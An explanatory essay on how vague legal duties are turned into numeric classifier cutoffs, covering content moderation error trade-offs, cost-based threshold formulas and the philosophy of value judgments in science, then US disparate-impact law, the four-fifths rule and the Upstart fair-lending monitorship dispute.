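# How legal and ethical requirements become classifier thresholds

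## How a score becomes a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, or posts into permitted and prohibited ones. Most classifiers give each item a score, often read as a probability, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold (or cutoff). Banks, social media companies and firms that handle personal data use classifiers to carry out duties that legislators and policy writers describe in ordinary words. A lender must avoid "unlawful discrimination". A platform must remove "illegal content". A hospital that releases patient records may have to keep the risk of identifying anyone "very small". These phrases contain no number, but the program needs one as its threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

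A few of these numbers are well known, such as the adverse impact ratio in US lending, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. Many others are stored in a configuration file.

### From a duty to an action

A law might oblige platforms to remove illegal threats. Whether a threat is illegal usually depends on what the writer meant, how a reader would take the words and what had passed between the two people before. A court can spend weeks on these questions, but a platform has seconds, so its policy staff write a working definition, perhaps "a statement that the writer will injure an identifiable person, in terms a reader would take seriously". This definition covers "I will break your legs" sent to a neighbour and excludes a rap lyric, but people could disagree about whether it covers "you'll regret this".

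Annotators, often contractors, then read several thousand posts and mark each one 1 for a threat or 0 for anything else. They have no way to enter "probably". *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reproduces one such set of instructions. Annotators received 100 posts already labelled as hate speech, along with the relevant Greek, Italian and UK laws, and entered a 1 or a 0 for each country according to whether they thought the post could be prosecuted there. A single digit thus records an answer to a question that a trial would otherwise decide, and annotators answer such questions differently. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets against Twitter's own policy. Near the boundary between hateful and merely nasty, the annotators agreed only moderately.

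Engineers train a model until its outputs come close to the labels that people gave. The trained model then gives any new post a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means that people following the working definition would probably have marked the post 1, but it has no direct connection to the statute.

When a platform uses an outside company's model, the scores can be even further from what the statute requires. Perspective API is a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which will close it after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its main score is for "toxicity", and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly as one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Threats get a separate score. A user in a GitHub discussion quotes an explanation that a toxicity score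 of 0.8 means eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. A platform that relied on such scores to meet a legal duty would be enforcing readers' impressions. Researchers have still relied heavily on the scores. Of the 223 papers that *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorts by use, 140 used the service as a measuring tool and 83 treated it as a system to test.

Who sets the threshold depends on the organisation. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes AI teams that build general models, "integrity" teams that turn these into models for particular policies, and a separate enforcement system that uses the predictions to delete content, demote it or send it to human review. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), company experts write the policies and train the models, and every model must meet accuracy benchmarks before deployment,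 though the page gives no figures for them.

Smaller sites use scores from another organization's classifier and choose only the cutoff, or keep the default. An older comment plugin from the Coral Project, by default, rejects any comment whose Perspective toxicity score exceeds 0.8, though the site's staff can change the setting. A reply in a GitHub discussion suggests starting at 0.7 for a similar model and adjusting the cutoff according to one's tolerance for false positives and false negatives. Occasionally, a company's leadership calls for a change in thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of January 2025 that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

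### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, and 10,000 of them (1%) are prohibited threats. That 1% is the base rate, the share of examined items that belong to the target category. The platform tries two cutoffs on the same scores.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited posts removed | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Prohibited posts missed (false negatives) | 2,000 | 5,000 |
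| Permitted posts removed (false positives) | 9,900 | 990 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 45% | 83% |

Recall is the share of prohibited posts that the system removes, here 8,000 of 10,000 at the looser cutoff. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it removes by mistake, 9,900 of 990,000. Precision is the share of removals that were right: 8,000 of 17,900. So a filter that errs on only one permitted post in a hundred still makes more wrong removals than right ones, because permitted posts outnumber prohibited ones 99 to 1. (Overall accuracy hides all this, since a filter that removed nothing would be right about 99% of the posts.)

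Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. With the looser cutoff's error rates, precision would drop to about 19% for hate and to 2% for violent hate. When they tested real classifiers, they found no cutoff that gave both high precision and high recall in any language they studied. Raising the cutoff did not make precision high, because offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5%. They also prompted GPT-5.1 to label tweets directly. Its recall was high but its precision was very low, and it returned only a yes or no, so there was no cutoff to adjust.

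A model is calibrated if, of the posts it scores 0.8, about 80% turn out to be prohibited. A badly calibrated model can still rank posts well, with most threats near the top, but its scores can't be read as probabilities. A common cause of poor calibration is a mismatch between training data and deployment. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes but the posts within each class look the same as before. Suppose engineers train a model on half threats and half harmless posts, then run it where 1% of posts are threats. By Elkan's formula, a post that scores 0.9 has about an 8% probability of being a threat.

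Engineers check calibration by grouping posts into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of posts that were actually prohibited. The average gap across bins is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that moderation models built on language models generate their verdict as text and do not directly output a probability for each class. This makes their calibration harder to check.

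### Weighing one error against the other

Neither column of the table is correct in itself. Choosing between them means deciding how bad each error is, and there is a standard formula for it. Write p for the probability that a post is prohibited, C_FP for the cost of a false positive (removing a permitted post) and C_FN for the cost of a false negative (leaving a prohibited one up). Removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

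(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cutoff is 0.5 if a missed threat and a wrongful removal are equally bad, and 0.2 if the missed threat is four times as bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the first derivation of this rule to the medical researchers Pauker and Kassirer in 1975, who wanted to know how likely an illness must be before treatment is worth its side effects. Elkan later derived it again for machine learning.

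In the table, moving from the stricter cutoff to the looser one removes 3,000 more threats and 8,910 more permitted posts. The looser cutoff is therefore better only for someone who thinks a missed threat is at least 2.97 times as bad as a wrongful removal. For that ratio, the formula sets the cutoff at 0.25, which matches the 25% share of threats among the extra posts removed.

One can also run the formula backwards to find the relative weight a cutoff gives to each kind of error. The 0.8 default in the Coral Project's plugin would imply that wrongly rejecting a comment is four times as bad as publishing a toxic one, if the score were a calibrated probability. Dominitz and Manski mention an American oncology guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug once a patient's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. Using that figure as a cutoff implies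 that a missed case is about 59 times as bad as needless treatment. A cutoff implies such a ratio even though the people who set it may never have considered one, and the ratio is often easier to debate than the cutoff.

The derivation rests on assumptions that fit content moderation poorly. It assumes that scores are calibrated, that correct decisions have no cost, and that costs are known and the same for every post. But even a correct removal can take up a reviewer's time or lead to an appeal. Elkan lets costs vary in an example about card payments, where refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving fraud loses the whole sum, and approving a genuine payment earns 2% of it. Minimizing expected cost then means refusing a $10 payment once fraud is about 40% likely, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. Threats presumably differ in the same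 way depending on whether one person or a million will read them, but a single cutoff treats them alike.

Costs are easy to get wrong even in banking. A widely used German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan shows that these figures are incoherent. A rejected applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not they would have repaid, so the two costs of rejection, 1 and 0, must be equal. Whoever wrote the matrix had measured a lost profit and a lost loan from different baselines. When the harm is a blocked joke or a frightened reader, there is no cash flow to check the figures against.

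### Targets, queues and defaults

Because such figures are hard to defend, organisations often choose the cutoff another way, such as by setting a minimum recall or precision and using the cutoff that meets it. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how one such target changed. They built a classifier to find news of violence affecting aid work for Insecurity Insight, a humanitarian organisation whose small staff of experts reviews flagged articles by hand. Insecurity Insight first asked for a recall of at least 85% in English, so that the classifier would miss few relevant articles. With a large new source of news added, that target would have raised the weekly reading from 46 articles to an estimated 951. The partners switched to a minimum precision of 90%, which lowered the estimate to 367 but meant missing more than half of the relevant English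 articles.

After deployment, staff confirmed 3.6 times as many relevant articles as before, because the wider search more than made up for the stricter cutoff. Although the duty was the same in every language, the precision targets for Arabic (80%) and French (62%) were lower, because the system collected fewer articles in those languages and the readers could tolerate more irrelevant ones.

Reviewer capacity can also set the cutoff directly. The system ranks posts by score, and reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. Current models rank posts fairly well. In the Twitter data, about half of hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working through such a list, ordered by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the staffing that Twitter reported, moderators would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate on average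 across six languages. Under this arrangement, which posts stay up depends on the budget for reviewers, and the cutoff moves whenever the company hires or fires them.

Setting a threshold to fill the available hours does not always make the best use of them, either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), by Chan, Han and colleagues, considers 100 people who might need a service, such as a medical screening. Each asks for it with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if the provider sends a prompt, and the provider serves requests in random order. With 40 places, the best policy is to prompt the 60 people with the highest scores, which yields 40 requests on average. With 10 places, the best policy is to prompt the top 30. This produces more requests than places, but prompting fewer people would leave too many places to those who asked unprompted. A fixed cutoff at the top 40, chosen from prediction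 errors alone, is not the best policy in either case.

If nobody chooses a cutoff, the software's default applies. In scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, a yes-or-no classifier returns yes when the probability exceeds 0.5. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example whose best cutoff is about 0.02. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested how the default affects counts of appeals to values such as security or achievement in news articles and party manifestos. At 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer appeals than expert annotators had. At the cutoff that maximised macro-F1, a common benchmark score that balances missed and false labels, it found 28% too many. Cutoffs that matched the annotators' own frequency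 came within 1% of the annotators' total. Their macro-F1 was no worse, but a team that compared only macro-F1 would have had no reason to prefer them.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes judging classifiers by the expected value of the decisions people make with them, which would at least make the costs explicit. A recall target also implies a cost ratio, because it fixes a cutoff, and that ratio will shift without notice if the model or the mix of posts changes.

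### A ladder of actions

Most systems can do more than remove a post or leave it up, so they can apply several thresholds to one score. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes three arrangements: a moderator sees the score and decides, a moderator sees only posts close to the threshold, or the site deletes everything above the threshold with no human involved. Whoever runs the site chooses which to use. Meta combines automatic removal with human review. Its *How technology detects violations* reports that most removals happen automatically, while some doubtful posts go to review teams.

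The same cost calculation can include human review. Suppose a review costs R and, for now, that reviewers never err. Review is better than leaving a post up when p × C_FN is greater than R, and better than automatic removal when (1 − p) × C_FP is greater than R. If a wrongful removal costs 10, a missed threat 40 and a review 1, the platform should leave up posts scoring below 0.025, automatically remove those above 0.9 and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review costs 5, the range sent to reviewers shrinks to scores from 0.125 to 0.5. At a cost of 8, the range disappears, leaving the single cutoff of 0.2 from the simple formula.

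Milder actions can be taken at lower scores. Attaching a warning label to an innocent post does less harm than deleting it, so C_FP is smaller and the cutoff is lower. A platform might label posts at 0.4, stop recommending them at 0.6 and delete them at 0.9. Users may never learn that their posts are no longer being recommended.

Reviewers make mistakes and get tired. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out where to place cutoffs under a fixed review budget, assumes calibrated probabilities and perfectly correct reviewers, and lists both assumptions among its limitations. When reviewers make mistakes, the middle band is worth less than calculated, especially for the ambiguous posts that tend to end up there.

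### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by how much each settles in advance. A rule fixes the test before any case arises, such as a maximum of 15 seconds of a film or a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a "reasonable" price or driving with "due care", leaves the test to whoever judges the case. Rules are easy to apply, and people know in advance what is allowed. But rules fit some cases badly, since the speed limit catches a driver who exceeds it on an empty road at dawn and permits 49 in thick fog. Standards fit individual cases better, but decisions take longer and are harder to predict.

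Most of the duties that classifiers carry out are standards, which call for judgment. A threshold such as "remove above 0.9" applies them with the rigidity of a rule, but without the advance notice that usually justifies rigidity. Unlike a driver with a speedometer, someone writing a post cannot see its score or work it out from the published policy, and the score may change when engineers retrain the model, even if the cutoff stays at 0.9. The score also still depends on judgment, because annotators had to decide, thousands of times over, which words a reader would take seriously. Only people who appeal to a human reviewer have the standard itself applied to their posts.

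### Rudner, Jeffrey and the division of labour

In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about a closely related step, from evidence that makes a claim probable to treating the claim as true. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". For example, people would demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. The 5% level of statistical significance is the same kind of choice, since it accepts a certain risk of error, and Rudner quoted a textbook as saying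 that nothing about it is sacred.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He replied that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgment. In Rudner's view, scientists who refuse to examine these judgments still make them, but haphazardly.

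Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the consequences of error, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know those consequences. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both uses. Adopting the strictest requirement would give the wrong answer for every less demanding use. Jeffrey's solution was to give both people the same probability and let each apply their own values, using the expected-value reasoning behind the cost formula above.

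Jeffrey acknowledged weaknesses in this view. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, it would be hard to put into practice, and it does not resemble science as people know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached. Jeffrey replied to Rudner's regress that scientists need not "accept" probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but still considered it one of the weightiest objections and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal.

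Machine learning practice largely follows Jeffrey in separating the estimate of a probability from the decision based on it. The scikit-learn guide distinguishes predicting the chance of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a service that sells scores to many customers lets each of them choose a cutoff. Leaving the final cutoff to the customer seems right, because the operators of a children's game and of a forum for war reporters have good reason to treat the same score differently. Using one cutoff for both would repeat the mistake in the vaccine example.

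Rudner's argument applies more strongly at the earlier stage of annotation. An annotator who enters a 1 or a 0 is accepting or rejecting a hypothesis about a post, with some idea of how sure to be, and the model learns from thousands of these decisions. If annotators are told "when in doubt, mark it as a threat", that value judgment affects every score, and a customer cannot remove it by adjusting the cutoff. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele makes a related argument about experts who advise governments. Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion by arguing that advisers cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results.

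Jeffrey's division of labour also has a technical limit. Dominitz and Manski show that, given plenty of data, separating prediction from decision does not make the decisions worse if the prediction model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true probabilities. A forecaster can then publish probabilities for users whose values the forecaster does not know. They doubt that most models in practice are correctly specified. When a model is not, a cutoff derived from the losses the user assigns to each kind of error can be wrong for that model's scores, and choosing the model and the cutoff together sometimes leads to smaller losses than choosing one after the other.

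## The four-fifths rule and a lender's model in the United States

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Black applicants met these requirements less often than white ones, and neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, as also prohibiting practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic.

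An employer may keep a test that disadvantages one group if the test serves a genuine business need and nothing less harmful would serve it as well. The law therefore forbids only unjustified adverse impact. Anyone applying it has to decide how big a gap between groups must be before it calls for a justification, and how much performance a business must give up to narrow the gap. Regulators set a number for the gap in the 1970s, but never for the loss of performance. An online lender and its independent monitor failed to agree on how much performance to give up in a dispute that ended in 2024.

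### Where 0.80 came from

The four-fifths rule is usually credited to a panel of professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. Some members wanted to question any selection rate below 90% of another group's, others preferred 70%, and they settled on 80%. Commission staff could calculate this ratio by hand, which would have been difficult with a statistical test.

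The four-fifths rule became national policy in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below four-fifths, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

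An employer whose ratio falls below 0.80 has to validate the procedure, usually with a study linking test results to performance at work, but has not necessarily broken the law. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the guidelines, one common type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 can usually avoid that work, so the cutoff matters much more than its status as a rule of thumb suggests.

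Courts have never treated 0.80 as a legal boundary. Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that served as Upstart's monitor, cites a 2009 case against New York City in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Some of the gaps in that case would have passed the four-fifths test, but the judge still accepted the government's initial showing of disparate impact because other statistical evidence was strong.

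### What the ratio measures

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, which meets a threshold of 0.80 but not one of 0.90. If the white approval rate stayed at 60%, the lender would need to approve at least 48% of Black applicants to meet the first threshold and at least 54% to meet the second.

The ratio depends heavily on the share of applicants the lender approves. In a hypothetical example, credit scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, but the average for Black applicants is about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The table shows how the ratio changes when the lender moves only the approval cutoff.

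| White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR | Black denial rate ÷ white denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.8% | 0.94 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 50.0% | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 21.8% | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 0.62 | 1.04 |

The applicants and the model are the same in every row. A generous bank would pass a threshold of 0.90 and a cautious one would fail a threshold of 0.80, so a lender can improve its AIR by approving more people. The refusal ratio in the last column moves the other way. Where the AIR is highest, Black applicants are refused 1.5 times as often as white applicants, and where it is lowest, the two refusal rates are almost equal. There is no mathematical reason to compare approvals rather than refusals. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates because it came from hiring, where employers usually turn most people away. In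 a business that approves most applicants, comparing approval rates makes gaps look small.

Small samples cause a different problem. If a lender approves six of ten white applicants and five of ten Black applicants, the AIR is again 0.83. One more Black approval would make it 1.00, and one fewer would make it 0.67. The two-standard-deviation test deals with this by asking whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. It divides the difference in approval rates by the variation one would expect if both groups had the same underlying rate:

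z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, p is the rate for all applicants, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A result above 2 counts as statistically significant. This convention comes partly from a 1977 footnote in which the Supreme Court observed that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that it arose by chance.

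For approval rates of 60% and 50%, the AIR is 0.83 regardless of the number of applicants, but z rises from 1.4 with 100 applicants in each group to 2.0 with 200 and 4.5 with 1,000. With 10,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 99% and 98% give a z of 5.8, although the AIR is 0.99. A large lender will therefore find almost any gap statistically significant, while a small employer may never find a significant one. Many institutions act on a gap only if it meets both tests, and they call the AIR requirement "practical significance". Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must also show practical significance. The First Circuit held in 2014 that a plaintiff need not, while the Second Circuit rejected a claim in 1991 because a statistically significant gap was of "limited magnitude".

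### A stricter ratio for lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rather than Title VII, covers credit of every kind, and the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. Federal agencies long applied disparate impact under both acts but never prescribed a method for testing credit models. Lenders borrowed the AIR from employment law and often set a stricter threshold than four-fifths. Relman Colfax describes 0.90 as a common threshold in financial institutions' internal tests.

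They defend the stricter number on practical grounds. A bank can change the inputs of an automated model, run it again on the same applicants and see what happens to both accuracy and approvals. An employer who replaces an interview with a written test can't find out nearly so easily whether the new method is fairer or even works. Because searching for alternatives is cheaper and more likely to succeed in lending, it makes sense to start searching at a smaller gap. (This is the expected-cost reasoning of the previous section, applied to investigations.)

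Having any practical threshold can also help the worst-off group. In an example from the same report, a new model raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that refused to let any group's ratio fall would have to reject the new model, but a lender with a threshold of 0.90 could adopt it, because the ratio for women remains far above the threshold.

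For interest rates, which are not yes-or-no decisions, lenders use the standardised mean difference instead. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation for everyone, and the usual threshold is 0.30. It can disagree with the AIR. In the table above, the standardised difference in scores is about 0.25 at every cutoff, which is below the threshold, but the AIR is below 0.90 in the last three rows.

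### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online platform on which banks and other investors fund consumer loans. Its machine-learning model uses information that is unusual in lending, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that Upstart charged graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. On December 1, 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model as a neutral monitor and publish the results. The firm worked with two technical consultancies, Sentrana and BLDS.

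Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started using graduates' incomes instead. It had also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested the model only after these changes and did not measure their effect.

The model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, which costs investors interest. A pricing engine then turns these predictions into an annual interest rate. The platform offers a loan if the rate is no higher than the lender's cap, and otherwise declines the application. Each lender sets its own cap. For its first tests, the monitor used a large partner bank's cap, which was also the most permissive. A stricter bank using the same predictions could well have had a lower AIR, for the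 reason shown in the table.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record race or sex, so the monitor calculated the AIR partly from other classifiers' estimates of who belonged to which group. It inferred race and national origin from surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50% probability of being Black and 50% of being white counted as half a person in each group. For sex, the monitor used first names and applied a cutoff of 80% probability instead of counting people fractionally.

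The tests followed the three steps that courts and regulators use for disparate impact:

1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, would a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

The monitor first compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Adjusting for a credit score would have assumed that no other score could predict as well with less adverse impact, and the monitor was investigating whether that was true. In data from early 2021, Black applicants had an AIR below 0.90, and the gap was statistically significant. The ratio for women was also adverse but above 0.90, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Differences in interest rates stayed within the 0.30 limit for every group. Relman Colfax's *Fair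 Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2022.

These results did not show that Upstart had broken the law. In the monitor's experience with other credit models, a gap of this kind for at least one group was not unusual. The monitor assumed without testing that the model passed the second step, because accurate prediction of default and early repayment would probably count as a legitimate need. It then began looking for alternatives.

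Separately, the monitor checked whether individual inputs were proxies for race, sex or age, which could have been disparate treatment. It did not find sufficient evidence that they were, although it could not test the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model creates internally. If the law had covered only disparate treatment, the investigation would probably have ended with that finding.

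### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender can look for a less discriminatory model without adding race to it or setting different cutoffs for different groups. The monitor's software tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, leaving some out, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. After training each version, it measured accuracy and the gaps between groups, using race only at this step.

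The monitor would recommend a version only if it passed ordinary validation checks and was not meaningfully less accurate than the existing model (the baseline). The version also could not push another group below 0.90, significantly widen the gap for a group already below that level, or predict risk much less accurately for another group. Improvements for the disadvantaged group had to be statistically significant, but they could be small.

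Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential figure that the reports call the Error Metric, where a lower value means better accuracy. Most of the candidate models were much too inaccurate or barely improved the AIR. Two merited closer study, and the monitor estimated their effects by assuming that the baseline model's predictions were correct.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
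|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, because it is paid for each accepted loan. Its partners would have borne the direct losses and might eventually have moved their capital elsewhere.

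The estimated losses are hard to interpret. They treat the baseline model as correct, which makes a model that disagrees with it look worse even where the new model is right. The monitor knew this assumption was false, since all three models predicted too many defaults in a sample of earlier loans, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. There was also no way to know how rejected applicants would have repaid. Still, Upstart and its partners could reasonably object to being asked to risk losses in the hope that the missing data would have favoured them.

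Model 2 was essentially as good as the baseline at predicting default alone, which suggests that its extra approvals would not have left borrowers with debts they could not repay. Model 4 had mixed results. It labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely defaulters but missed more of the people who did default.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated the baseline before the monitor finished, so the alternatives were out of date. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions, and the argument became about that method.

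### How much accuracy is too much to lose

Upstart and the monitor both began with cross-validation. This means dividing past loans into equal parts, or folds, training the model on all but one, measuring its error on the fold left out, and repeating until each fold has been left out once. A model's average error varies with how the data are divided, and the two sides handled that variation differently. Invented figures make their methods easier to compare.

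| Fold | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 120 | 124 | 4 |
| 3 | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| 4 | 110 | 114 | 4 |
| 5 | 130 | 136 | 6 |
| Average | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

The baseline column averages 110, with a standard error of about 7, so on new but similar data the average would fall between 103 and 117 about 68% of the time. The monitor called this range the Uncertainty Interval. The alternative's average of 115 falls within it, so the monitor would have treated the alternative as good enough.

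Upstart looked at the last column, which gives the difference between the two models' errors on each fold. Some folds are harder than others for both models to predict, and subtracting one error from the other removes that shared difficulty. The difference is about 5 on every fold, more than ten times its standard error, so the alternative is clearly worse on this test. Upstart used the same paired method, with at least 15 comparisons, to decide whether an ordinary update was better than its existing model.

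The standard error for Upstart's actual baseline was 10 points, so the 68% interval extended 10 points either side of the average and the 95% interval extended 20. The monitor chose the 68% interval because a model near the edge of the 95% interval would be more likely to perform worse than the baseline. Model 2, at 4.8 points, fell inside the 68% interval, while Model 4, at 15.3, fell only inside the 95% interval.

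Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate on this kind of data. The monitor did not really dispute that a small difference existed, but argued that it might not matter in practice. It reasoned that by putting the baseline into use, Upstart had accepted that the baseline's error might turn out several points higher than average, so Upstart could hardly call another model in the same range inadequate. The monitor compared this to "banding" in employment, where employers treat candidates with nearly equal test scores as tied.

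A weakness of that argument is that accepting results that vary around 110 is different from accepting a higher average. An investor who tolerates good and bad years has not agreed to a lower average return. The interval also depends on the amount of testing. It would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5 if the monitor had used Upstart's 15 folds, though the monitor thought the smaller figure too narrow because those folds were not fully independent. More testing would therefore reduce the loss that Upstart had to tolerate, even if each point of error still cost its investors the same amount. Model 2 would still have passed with the narrower interval, but only by 0.2 points.

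The monitor had better evidence from a test on later loans. It trained a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-back loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. Changes in the economy and in the applicants apparently mattered more than the difference between the models. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative benefited indirectly from information about the test period. The monitor also could not run the test on Upstart's full model. The result makes the monitor's position more plausible but does not establish how Model 2 would have performed.

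Upstart refused mainly for commercial reasons. It sold predictions to lenders and investors who could leave if those predictions became less accurate, whereas a traditional bank might be able to tolerate a slightly worse model. Upstart also argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would make Upstart's models unacceptably inaccurate.

The monitor replied that alternatives would rarely pass a strict test of equality. Developers choose the baseline because it scores best on a particular metric, so a model chosen partly for another purpose will usually score a little worse. With enough data, a paired test will detect the gap. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wrote in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially,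 but the monitor did not verify this.

The two kinds of gap were treated inconsistently. A difference in approvals had to be both statistically significant and large before Upstart searched for an alternative, but any statistically significant loss of accuracy, however small, could rule the alternative out. For its own updates, Upstart usually required an improvement of at least one point to justify the cost of switching. That suggests it could tolerate some loss of accuracy, though far less than 10 points. A limit stated in lost profit or additional defaults would have been easier to defend than either side's statistic, but someone would have had to decide how much profit to give up for a fairer model.

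Existing law did not settle the matter. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful method. Bank examiners' guidance referred to an alternative that was "approximately equally effective". Some courts had required an "equally effective" alternative, although at least one took that to mean comparable rather than identical. Some lenders had their own limits, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure, often because they already tolerated that much deterioration before rebuilding a model.

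Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court could side with Upstart and reject any alternative that did not match the baseline on Upstart's own metric. The firm also thought a court or regulator might require a lender to accept a larger loss than the firm had. Its recommendation, which included a statistical interval, was therefore a prediction about what a court was likely to decide.

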